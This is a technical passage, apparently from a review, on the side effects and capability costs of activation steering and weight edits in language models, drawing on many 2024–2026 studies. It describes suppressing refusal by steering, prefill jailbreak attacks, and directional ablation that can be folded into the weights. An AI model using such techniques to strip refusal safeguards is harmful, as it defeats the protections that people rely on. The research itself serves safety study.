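Kortukov and colleagues compared FPCG with activation addition on the same model, steering each of the six behaviours up and down. In each of these 12 scenarios, they chose the strongest coefficient at which fewer than 10% of responses were in a format the scoring program couldn't read. At these settings, activation addition raised the perplexity of the text in 9 of the 12 scenarios, whereas FPCG raised it in only one. The format check had therefore missed changes that showed up in perplexity.

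The count of nine is not strong evidence on its own. If perplexity were equally likely to rise or fall in each scenario, nine or more rises would occur about 7% of the time. The contrast with FPCG is stronger evidence, as is the fact that the sharp rises mostly came with large coefficients. Kortukov and colleagues also varied the coefficients coarsely. They scaled each vector to the average length of an activation and used steps of 0.5, so even the smallest vector they added was half as long as an average activation. With smaller steps, they might have found coefficients that had nearly the same effect and did less damage.

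FPCG also has a built-in advantage on perplexity, because all its sentences come from the unmodified model, which would assign them high probability. Kortukov and colleagues do not say which model calculated the perplexity, but if it was the original, a low figure was almost guaranteed. FPCG did less well on the format check. When it was used to increase sycophancy, 15% of the responses lacked a readable verdict, more than the 10% limit for activation addition.

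Results on other models were mixed. On gpt-oss-20b, activation addition ruined almost every response for three of the behaviours, while FPCG still had an effect. On QwQ-32B, activation addition usually changed behaviour more than FPCG did. The developers of the less sycophantic chatbot would need more computing time to use FPCG, since the model has to write ten sentences for each one it keeps.

### A matrix of side effects

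Steering can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways even when its text remains fluent. To look for these changes, researchers can steer each behaviour in turn and measure all of them. The results form a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. The diagonal entries are the intended effects, and the off-diagonal entries are possible side effects.

Ong and colleagues built the largest such matrix for steering, covering 67 behaviours in three models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). The behaviours ranged from giving examples and admitting uncertainty to detecting harmful intent. The researchers computed a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour and kept it as a row only if it reliably changed the intended behaviour. This left 47 to 52 rows per model, with all 67 behaviours as columns.

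To fill in a row of the matrix, they steered each model with five coefficients on 96 prompts, taking four replies at each setting. The prompts included vague requests, faulty code, angry customers and borderline-harmful questions, because a side effect on refusal, for example, can't appear unless a prompt gives the model something to refuse. For each prompt and measured behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the judge's scores against the coefficient. They then multiplied the average slope by the width of the coefficient range to get the matrix entry. Each model wrote about 128,000 replies in total.

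Some of the largest side effects in Gemma-3-4B, on the four-point scale, were:

| Steered behaviour | Measured behaviour | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Taking initiative | +1.09 |
| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Taking initiative | Giving examples | +0.91 |
| Giving minimal answers | Taking initiative | −0.90 |
| Using analogies | Simplicity for novices | +0.89 |

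These figures measure the change from the strongest downward steering to the strongest upward steering. Steering in only one direction from zero would produce roughly half as much change.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. In a smaller control experiment, random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the effects. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

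A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Many vectors made replies either terser or more elaborate, with more examples, explanation and initiative. Developers who steer against sycophancy could therefore see a dozen other scores change mostly because the replies have become longer. However, about half of the significant side effects remained largely unchanged after Ong and colleagues removed this pattern.

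Side effects between two behaviours also depended on which one was steered. Steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. One plausible reason is that a thorough answer includes caveats, while a model steered to express doubt may give caveats and leave out other detail. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign.

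Because of this asymmetry, the cosine similarity between two steering vectors can't fully predict their side effects. Researchers often compare vectors with this measure, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. But the similarity of A to B is the same as that of B to A, so it can't predict effects with opposite signs. In tests on behaviours held out of the fit, ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects. Ong and colleagues raised this to only 23% by choosing the best of several variants for each model. Similarity to the refusal direction did not usefully predict the effect on refusal either, although researchers often assume that a vector far from that direction will leave refusal unchanged.

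### Forecasting a side effect

Ong and colleagues then tried to predict the matrix without steering the model at all. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies from each model and used them to fit two things. The first was a probe for each behaviour, which estimates the judge's score from the activations at a later layer. The second was a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the activations at the layer where the vector enters. For a steering vector vₐ and a probe r_b, the forecast is

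predicted effect of A on B = (Wvₐ) · r_b

The matrix W estimates what the vector becomes by the later layer, and the product measures how far that estimate points along the probe for B.

The forecast effect of A on B can differ from that of B on A, because steering and measuring use different vectors. In a toy case with two numbers per token, where W changes nothing, suppose the steering vectors for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their probes are (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). The forecast effect of A on B is +0.5, and that of B on A is −0.5. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is zero, which would suggest no effect in either direction.

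The forecasts were better than chance but far from reliable. Ong and colleagues held out a steered behaviour and predicted the ranking of its side effects. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for ordinary cosine similarity. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours whose probes worked well on unsteered text.

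Among the tenth of side effects with the largest predicted size, the forecast predicted the direction correctly in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity was correct in 66% to 75% of cases, and its difference from the forecast was within the margin of error for every model. The new method's clearer advantages are that it produces better rankings and covers behaviours for which no working steering vector exists.

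The top tenth of the forecast's predictions contained only about a fifth of the largest measured effects, though the predicted direction was right for at least 90% of those. Some behaviours change easily whatever the researchers steer, and a list of those behaviours identified the largest effects better than the forecast did, but compiling the list requires a matrix of measured effects. The chatbot's developers could use a forecast to decide which behaviours to test first, but a small predicted effect would not justify skipping a test.

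### Side effects among safety behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, filled in fewer rows but compared several steering methods. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B toward five aims: suppressing refusal, reducing two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a supplied text and making unsupported claims), and reducing explicit and implicit bias. They measured the results on 18 datasets, which also covered sycophancy, reasoning, moral judgment and political views.

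Two of the five methods that Siu and colleagues used, DIM and ACE, remove a direction. DIM ablates the direction at all layers, while ACE resets the component along it to a typical value instead of zero. The other three, CAA, PCA and LAT, add vectors calculated in different ways. For each method, the researchers searched for the most effective setting among those with a KL divergence of at most 0.1 on harmless prompts.

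They summarize the off-target changes in a figure called entanglement:

entanglement = √(average of the squared changes in the off-target scores)

Squaring gives more weight to large changes. If one of four scores changes by 20 points and the others stay the same, entanglement is 10. If all four change by 5 points, entanglement is 5. The average size of the change is 5 points in both cases. The formula also treats improvements and losses alike, so high entanglement doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

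The largest losses, of up to 76%, were in social behaviours such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation. Suppressing refusal lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26%, but the effect ranged from severe in Llama to negligible in Qwen. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Because the same kind of intervention can have opposite side effects in different models, it is risky to rely on a safety check done on another model.

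Reasoning appeared robust, with average entanglement below 2%. But it was tested mainly with multiple-choice questions, and the filter had already excluded settings with a large divergence, so this result is weak evidence that a steered model can still write out a long solution. When Siu and colleagues dropped the filter, steering often became more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement frequently more than doubled. Applying the hook only to prompts that resembled the target cases recovered much of the loss. This worked less well for bias, because those prompts were too similar to ordinary ones and the hook also activated outside the target cases.

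Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness (the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves) by entanglement. This ratio can be high even when a method has little effect. On Qwen, ACE scored 9.68 for suppressing refusal, where it achieved more than half of the possible change. LAT scored 8.37 for reducing bias, although no method achieved a fifth of the possible improvement on that task. A developer who needs a large change can't tell from the ratio whether LAT's side effects would stay low at a higher strength.

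### When the total score hides the change

A single score for the target behaviour can improve even when steering mainly affects other outputs. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), Raedler, Li and colleagues steered pretrained and fine-tuned models to reduce social bias. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned models. The aggregate metrics did not show this difference.

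Suppose, for example, that a model completes 100 sentences and produces 45 stereotyped endings, 30 that go against the stereotype and 25 that make no sense in context. Stereotyped endings make up 60% of those that make sense. After steering, there are still 45 stereotyped endings, but 45 now go against the stereotype and only 10 make no sense. The stereotyped share has fallen to 50%, which looks like perfect balance, yet the model produces as many stereotypes as before. Reporting all three counts would show this.

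Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning that they concentrate in fewer directions, so a steering vector would overlap with more behaviours unrelated to bias. If they are right, the side effects of steering depend partly on earlier changes to the weights, and a vector that works cleanly on a pretrained model needs to be tested again after the model is fine-tuned into a chatbot.

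### The missing matrix for weight edits

Nobody appears to have published a comparable behaviour-by-behaviour matrix for fine-tuning or targeted parameter edits. Yang and colleagues ran their eleven side-effect measures on LoRA and full fine-tuning, but they did not train a model toward each behaviour and measure all the others. Work on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly, would fill at most a few rows of such a matrix.

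Weight orthogonalization performs the same computation as directional ablation at all layers, so the DIM results in *SteeringSafety* should also hold for models with the corresponding directions removed from their weights. These results can't replace measurements of fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning may change many directions at once.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a broad audit of other weight edits. Pope and colleagues used a language model to find behaviours to compare, rather than choosing them in advance. It read the original and edited models' replies to the same group of prompts and described how they differed. A second language model then used the description to judge which model had written each of a new set of replies, without being told the answer. Pope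 and colleagues kept a description only if it helped tell the two models' new replies apart after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

They applied this to a Llama 3 8B model after ten ROME edits, each meant to change one fact. Using prompts about 135 personality traits and attitudes, they confirmed a difference in 41 of them on average. The edited model drifted toward Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edited facts involved Tirana, the Albanian capital. It also endorsed dominance more often and justified harm more readily. A standard test that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change on the same traits.

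The differences were real but mostly subtle. Using the confirmed descriptions to match one reply from each model to its source would succeed about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The results also depended heavily on the choice of prompts. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter showed no confirmed differences on the personality prompts. On prompts about people and other named subjects, it showed confirmed differences in 10 of 50 groups, where its completions were vaguer and less accurate.

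These audits don't show whether steering or weight editing has fewer side effects, because Pope and colleagues did not test steering and their edits had different aims from the vectors in the other studies. A fair comparison would need the same behaviours, prompts and judge for both methods. LoRA would make this feasible because researchers could train one small edit for each behaviour and multiply BA by a range of coefficients, just as they do with a steering vector. They could then compare the two rows for sycophancy at settings that made the chatbot equally willing to disagree.

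## What it costs to add a steering vector

A hook that adds a steering vector makes the same change to every activation it reaches. In the sycophancy example, it pushes the chatbot toward disagreement equally hard whether a user insists that the Earth is flat or wants help with a spreadsheet. The push can help only in the first case, but it disturbs the activations in both, and a larger coefficient disturbs them more.

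### Why stronger steering does more damage

The effect of a push depends on how large it is compared with the activation it joins. In most transformers, a normalization step rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each attention or MLP component reads it. If the hook has made the stream longer, this step shrinks everything in it, including what the model had already worked out about the text. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the hook adds a vector at right angles to it:

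| Length of the push | New length | Change in direction | Original content left after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 6° | 99.5% |
| 5 | 11.2 | 27° | 89% |
| 10 | 14.1 | 45° | 71% |
| 20 | 22.4 | 63° | 45% |

Adding a steering vector of magnitude 1 leaves the activation nearly intact, but at magnitude 20, the next component receives the original content at less than half its usual strength.

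Training also fits the weights of later layers to the activations that arise during training. A large push can create activations unlike any of those, which the later layers may handle poorly. Researchers often describe the region where activations normally lie as a manifold, a curved surface inside the much larger space of possible activations. On this account, strong steering does damage because it pushes activations off the manifold.

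### Preference and utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turned this account into formulas and compared them with measurements. They took prompts with a matched pair of answers, one expressing the target concept and the other its opposite, such as an enthusiastic and a scathing review of the same restaurant. Preference is the model's leaning toward one answer or the other. Utility is the probability that the model does the task at all, whichever way it leans. If P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of the two answers, then

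preference = ln(P₊/P₋)

utility = ln((P₊ + P₋)/(1 − P₊ − P₋))

These formulas assume that the probability of each answer is a shared utility multiplied by a preference, and that the two are independent. The following made-up probabilities show how they can come apart:

| Steering | P₊ | P₋ | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 | −1.10 | −0.41 |
| Moderate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 | −0.41 |
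| Strong | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.39 | −2.94 |

Moderate steering reverses the preference without reducing utility. Increasing the strength further shifts the preference only slightly more, and the model then rarely gives either answer.

Xu and colleagues then modelled how both quantities change with the coefficient α. They assumed that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it lies from the manifold, and described the decline with a validity function:

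D(α) = [1 + (α − α₀)²/L]^(−p)

Validity is 1 at α₀, where the steered activation is closest to the manifold. L sets how far the coefficient can move before validity drops noticeably, and p sets how steeply it then drops. Positive and negative coefficients have separate values of all three. The two curves are

preference = (kα + c)·D(α) + b

utility = c′·D(α) + b′

where k measures how well the steering vector lines up with the model's own direction for the concept, and the other letters are constants. Steering moves preference directly through kα, but it affects utility only by lowering validity.

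For example, suppose α₀ = 0, L = 4, p = 1, k = 1 and c = b = 0. At coefficients of 1, 2 and 4, validity is 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and preference is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8. Utility falls throughout, and beyond a coefficient of 2, more steering also weakens the intended behaviour. With p = ½, preference would level off instead of falling.

Xu and colleagues tested the curves on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B with a psychopathy questionnaire, a set of power-seeking prompts and ten AxBench concepts. They fitted the curves to steering vectors, LoRA edits and fine-tuned edits of one MLP matrix, multiplying each trained edit by a range of coefficients. The three methods are comparable because each changes the output of a linear layer. Adding a scaled steering vector αv to that output is the same as adding αv to the layer's constant bias term. Adding a scaled edit αΔW to the layer's matrix changes the output by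 αΔWh, which varies with the layer's input h.

The curves fitted well. R², the usual measure of fit, is 1 for a perfect fit, 0 for a curve no better than a flat line at the average, and negative for anything worse. It was above 0.95 in most settings and never below 0.83.

### How well the account holds up

A good fit is weak evidence here, because the preference curve has up to nine adjustable parameters and the utility curve eight, and many other formulas with that many parameters would fit a smooth rise and fall. Xu and colleagues also ran a harder test, fitting the curves on one set of examples and testing them on another. For steering vectors, the utility curves had an R² of at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 settings. The preference curves did worse, with R² ranging from −0.14 to 0.99. For the fine-tuned edits, all four preference curves on AxBench predicted worse than a flat line, and one had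 an R² of −12.03.

The formulas therefore describe the loss of utility under steering vectors well, but they describe the behavior of fine-tuned edits less reliably. The test doesn't establish what causes the loss, because Xu and colleagues never measured how far the activations lay from the manifold. They inferred the decline in validity from the decline in utility that it was supposed to explain. Their utility score also doesn't fully measure usefulness, since a steered model would lose points for giving an equally good answer in different words.

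Other findings suggest that a steering vector's direction matters as well as its size. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores on tasks it was not aimed at, and that reversing the vector erased these gains or turned them into losses. If only distance from the usual activations mattered, both directions should have done similar damage. A likelier explanation is that the steered concept overlaps with other behaviours.

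*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes the fragility of steering to a few directions along which the model's behaviour changes very sharply. In three models of seven to eight billion parameters, these directions made up 1% to 5% of a steering vector's squared length, but steering along them alone reversed the intended behaviour in every condition tested. Removing them left the vector almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity above 0.974 to the original, but reduced its curvature (how abruptly the behaviour responds to it) by a median factor of four. This reduction is unsurprising because the sharp directions are defined by their high curvature. The reversals are more informative, but they concern control of the target behaviour and don't show that the same directions cause a loss of ability.

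The length of the steered activation also matters, and making it longer than normal can help. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, rotated activations toward a steering direction in seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, which let them set the angle and length separately. At their strongest setting, where the activation's cosine similarity to the steering direction was 0.7, making each activation 20% longer than normal reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text by a factor of about 1.8 and hardly changed the scores for the steered concept. This suggests that abnormal length was not the problem.

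Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a strongly expressed concept crowds out other information when the activation vector's total length is fixed. Another possibility is that later layers' additions have less relative effect on a longer residual stream vector, which would help if those layers respond badly to the unfamiliar direction.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) rightly lists the idea that steering pushes activations off the manifold as only one of several hypotheses. Another is that a single constant shift is too simple to reproduce the change a behaviour needs in every context. Adding random vectors of the same length and checking whether ability falls as fast would test the manifold hypothesis more directly.

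### Comparing strengths across models

Because activations differ in length between layers and between models, Raj supplements the raw coefficient with relative strength,

η = |α|·m/r

where m is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. Raj first rescales the vectors for different behaviours at a layer to their average length, so that all of them have the same m. If m is 4 and r is 20, a coefficient of 2 gives η = 0.4. At a layer where activations have an average length of 80, the same vector and coefficient give η = 0.1. By this measure, the weakest steering that Kortukov and colleagues tried had a relative strength of 0.5.

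Relative strength is an average, and the same push is stronger relative to a shorter activation. If a token's activation is half the average length, a push with η = 0.4 has a relative strength of 0.8. Aparin and Gaintseva found that activation lengths varied much more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen.

Equal relative strength doesn't guarantee equal side effects either. Raj steered one behaviour at a time with η fixed at 0.20 and measured the others at seven depths in each model. The unintended changes were two to six times as large about 42% of the way through the layers as at the other depths. Relative strength makes reports from different models easier to compare, but developers still have to measure the damage in their own model.

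### A cost frontier for four models

How far developers can steer a model depends on how much loss they will accept. Raj measured this as a cost frontier, the largest behavioural change obtainable at each permitted level of loss. The study tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, survival instinct, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), myopic reward (preferring immediate rewards) and coordination with other AI systems. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 cases.

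For each behaviour, Raj computed difference-of-means vectors at every layer and chose the layer where they moved the behaviour most. Raj scored behaviour by the probability the model gave to the matching answer of two. Raj then tried coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and measured the change in accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, using 1,418 to 1,500 questions from each.

Raj allowed a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each benchmark. A coefficient qualified only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in score stayed within that limit on all three benchmarks. Raj chose the qualifying coefficient with the largest behavioural effect, or zero if none helped, then kept the layer and coefficient fixed and repeated the tests on new questions. A setting passed if it still changed the behaviour by more than chance and again stayed within the limit on every benchmark.

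| Permitted loss | Cases with any steering | Survived retesting | Share of steered cases | Share of all 56 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

With a one-point budget, 32 of the 56 cases ended up with no steering. A coefficient of 0.25, which Raj did not try, might have stayed within the budget in some of them. Of the 24 steered settings, 23 kept their behavioural effect on new questions, but only nine stayed within the budget. The average behavioural gain across all the settings was 0.125 before freezing and 0.124 after, equivalent to raising the probability of the intended answer by about 12 percentage points.

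Raj acknowledges that limited sample sizes may explain part of the poor result at the one-point limit, and this effect could be large. Suppose a setting does no harm but flips 7% of the answers, equally in both directions. On 1,500 questions, the 95% interval would extend about 1.3 points below the measured change, so the setting would pass only if accuracy happened to rise by at least 0.3 points. That would happen on all three benchmarks, as required, only about 3% of the time. A setting that flipped fewer answers would pass more often, but the settings that qualified in the first round did so partly by luck, which would not carry over to new questions.

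With a budget of three points, the same harmless setting would pass about 96% of the time. But 11 of the 55 steered settings exceeded the budget on retesting. Some of these probably caused real losses, though not necessarily of more than three points.

MMLU was most often the first benchmark to reach the allowed drop in Llama 3.1, while HellaSwag was often the first in the other three models. With an allowed drop of three points, 12 of 14 settings stayed within the limit in Qwen2.5, but only 8 of 14 did in Mistral.

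### Skills outside the budget

The three-point settings raised perplexity on Wikipedia text and lowered GSM8K accuracy by about ten points on average. Stronger steering tended to lower GSM8K accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.57 between relative strength and accuracy loss, so the decline is unlikely to be pure noise even though the test was small.

The hook probably did more damage on GSM8K than on MMLU because, as in Bhandari and Wade's tests, it acted on every token of a written solution in GSM8K but on little more than the choice of a letter in MMLU. A frontier based on multiple-choice questions can therefore make steering look safer than it is for a chatbot that writes out its answers.

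### Learned vectors and random ones

Raj also checked whether the behavioural gains came from the vectors' direction or from disturbing the model in general. At each of 109 distinct settings, Raj compared the learned vector with 20 vectors of each of three kinds. The first were random vectors of the same length. The second were computed from the same examples after randomly swapping which answer in each pair counted as showing the behaviour. The third were random vectors scaled to cause the same KL divergence as the learned vector on prompts about the other behaviours.

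All three controls had average effects near zero, compared with 0.124 for the learned vectors. The learned vector outperformed at least 97.5% of the random vectors of equal length at 105 of the 109 settings. It did the same against the KL-matched vectors at 92 settings and against the swapped-label vectors at 79. The swapped-label vectors are harder to outperform, probably because swapping labels at random leaves part of the true direction in the vector, and rescaling to full length then magnifies that part.

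These results show that the vectors carry specific information about the behaviours. Raj compared the controls only on behaviour, though, so we don't know whether the capability loss is also specific to those directions. Running MMLU and GSM8K with the random vectors would have tested the manifold account directly.

### From multiple choice to written replies

The behavioural gains did not always carry over to written replies. Raj had each model answer 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, both without steering and with the three-point settings in each direction. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each reply from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, without being told which model or setting had produced it.

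| Behaviour | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. Steering toward refusal did not increase refusals, and steering against hallucination slightly raised the hallucination score. The table's averages leave out 12 sets of replies in which Llama 3.1 failed to stop, which include some of the worst text that steering produced. Seven of these sets came from steering against refusal and five from steering toward hallucination.

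Sycophancy steering was less reliable on new topics. Raj built vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. Among the nine conditions with a clear gain on the original topic, the median gain on the new topic was less than half as large. Developers who choose a coefficient using questions on one topic may get much less benefit from it on another.

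### Feature steering at its default strength

Steering without a limit on capability loss can do much more damage. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer in *Mind the Performance Gap*. Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire, turns a request such as "be funny" into a steering intervention. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The tool generates examples with and without the requested behaviour, finds the features that distinguish them and sets new values for those features.

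The researchers tried 14 requests on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The models answered 171 MMLU questions with written reasoning, and GPT-4o-mini rated each reply's behaviour and coherence on a five-point scale.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no intervention | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
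| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 70B, no intervention | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 17.8 points in the smaller model and 12.1 in the larger one, compared with the untouched models. The drops in the abstract are larger, from 66% to 46% and from 87% to 73%, because they compare steering with prompting.

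The losses varied widely with the request. In the 8B model, accuracy was 60.8% when Auto Steer made replies concise, 32.2% when it made them humorous and 24.7% when it made them educational. Guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%. Sprejer and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, and incoherent replies often lacked one. The accuracy figures therefore mix lost ability with damaged text, so the near-chance score doesn't mean that the model had forgotten everything.

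The drops are far too large to be noise, but they were measured at only one strength, the tool's default. A weaker setting might have kept much of the behavioural effect with smaller drops. The default may also have been stronger relative to the activations in the smaller model than in the larger one, so the results don't establish that steering harms larger models less.

### Which behaviours tolerate steering

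The type of behaviour also affects how well steering works. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100. Trait expression typically rose to a peak at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped as the coefficient grew. Xu and colleagues' formulas produce this pattern when validity declines steeply.

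| Type of behaviour | Trait score, steering | Trait score, prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a tendency but can't supply the knowledge that an impersonation needs. A vector for Marie Curie may change the tone of a reply without supplying facts about her life. On this evidence, sycophancy is among the more suitable targets for steering.

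Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, and average relevance was 44.0 with steering and roughly 80 with prompting. The averages appear to include replies at coefficients far beyond the useful range, so they probably overstate the damage at a well-chosen setting. Bas and Novak also found that, at least for a vegan persona, vectors computed from more examples could be used at larger coefficients before the text deteriorated. Averaging over more examples removes noise that would disturb the model without strengthening the intended behaviour.

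### Steering only when it is needed

The simplest way to lower the cost is to stop steering the prompts that don't need it. Conditional steering adds a gate g, which depends on the input, so that the hook computes

x′ = x + gαv

with g close to 0 on most prompts and close to 1 on those that call for the intervention. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat with a vector that made the model more resistant to harmful requests. One gate was a small probe that read the model's own activations. It left 80% of the prompts in MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, unsteered and steered 67% of the prompts in a set of attacks. A separate safety model, Llama Guard 2, left all the MT-Bench prompts alone and caught 70% of the attack prompts.

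If the damage were spread evenly over harmless prompts, the probe would reduce the average damage by about 80%, because it triggered steering on only a fifth of them. It would also lose part of the benefit, because it left a third of the attack prompts unsteered. Stickland and colleagues observed this kind of trade-off, with slightly less resistance to attacks and much better performance on ordinary requests. Some of the attack prompts were not clearly harmful, so the gates were better than those percentages suggest.

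Later gates work on smaller units than a whole prompt. CAST and DSAS set the strength of steering token by token. *GAPS* (2026) adds a second gate for each number in an activation. One part of this gate selects the numbers that distinguish the behaviour from its opposite, and the other checks whether they currently need changing. The extra computation per token is of the same order as adding the vector. According to Raj, *GAPS* reports a better balance between behaviour and capability than earlier methods.

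The chatbot's gate would have to recognise when a user is inviting flattery. That is harder than spotting a request for a bomb recipe, because an honest question and a leading one can differ by only a few words. When the gate applies the vector by mistake, the prompt gets the full coefficient, so the developers still need a vector that does little damage.

### Training the model to tolerate the vector

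Stickland and colleagues addressed this with KL-then-steer (KTS), which trains the model before anyone steers it. During training, a hook adds randomly chosen steering vectors at random strengths while the model reads ordinary, harmless prompts. The training adjusts a LoRA edit to minimise

KL(edited model with the vector ‖ original model without it)

averaged over prompts and vectors. In effect, the model learns to answer harmless prompts as it would have done without the hook. Some training batches have no vector, so that the edited model also behaves normally when the hook is off. The method could in principle have taught the model to ignore steering altogether. In practice the vector still worked on attacks, probably because they look unlike the prompts used in training.

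The strongest test was a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. MT-Bench measured the loss of capability, with GPT-4 grading the replies out of 10.

| Model | Coefficient | Successful prefill attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.5 | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | −0.75 | 74% | 4.67 |
| KTS | 0 | 90% | 6.63 |
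| KTS | −0.5 | 88% | 6.43 |
| KTS | −0.75 | 74% | 5.17 |

At a coefficient of −0.75, 74% of the attacks succeeded against both models, so their MT-Bench scores can be compared at equal steering effect. KTS scored half a point higher, recovering about a quarter of the 1.86 points that the original model lost to steering. At −0.5, KTS lost less on MT-Bench but resisted one fewer prefill attack, out of only 50.

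According to the abstract, the best version prevented 44% of jailbreak attacks with almost no loss of performance. That version combined KTS with a second LoRA edit trained for harmlessness. In the main results table, it lowered the success rate of ordinary jailbreaks from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of about a third.

The benefits of KTS also carried over to sycophancy. Stickland and colleagues steered the same trained model against agreeing with answers that users suggested. At a given coefficient, it chose the suggested answer less often than the original model did and gave more correct answers. They had trained it with vectors for concepts such as crime and anger, so the tolerance it learned was not limited to one behaviour. However, KTS changes the model's parameters, so developers have to train and test a weight edit as well as a hook.

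### Training the vector instead

More recent work has mostly left the model unchanged and trained the vector. Xu and colleagues developed SPLIT, which widens the probability gap between the preferred answer and its opposite while keeping both reasonably probable. On AxBench's combined score for effect, relevance and fluency, SPLIT reached 1.65 out of 2 in both Gemma and Qwen, compared with about 1.0 for difference-of-means vectors. The best other training method scored 1.56 in Gemma and 1.64 in Qwen, so most of the improvement came from training the vector rather than from SPLIT's particular objective.

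Yang and colleagues' wider comparison supports this. Trained vectors generally offered a better balance between effect and side effects than difference-of-means vectors did. But every steering method they tested that had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt also caused more side effects overall. On Gemma-2-2B, the prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 points out of 2 and lowered the relevance of replies by 0.11. The difference-of-means vector raised the concept score by only a third as much and lowered relevance by 0.27. A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48.

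The chatbot's developers should therefore try a prompt first. If the prompt isn't strong enough, they can use a trained vector to push the behaviour further, and stop raising its coefficient when the losses become unacceptable.

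## What it costs to remove a direction, by hook or by weight edit

Directional ablation subtracts only an activation's component along the chosen direction, so unlike activation addition, it changes the activations at some tokens a lot and at others hardly at all. Developers can run ablation as a hook or build it into the weights. If they remove the direction completely at every layer, both versions compute the same thing, so they do the same damage.

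### Why the hook and the edit match

Every attention and MLP component ends in a matrix W that writes to the residual stream. If the stream holds x and the matrix receives the input t, the stream afterwards holds x + Wt. Directional ablation multiplies this by P = I − r̂r̂ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged:

P(x + Wt) = Px + PWt

The hook has already removed r̂ from x after the previous write, so Px = x. The result is

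x + PWt = x + W′t, where W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

If W′ replaces W, the model computes exactly this without a hook. The same step applies to each write in turn, starting with the token embeddings, which are the first vectors in the stream. Arditi and colleagues published this proof along with the method.

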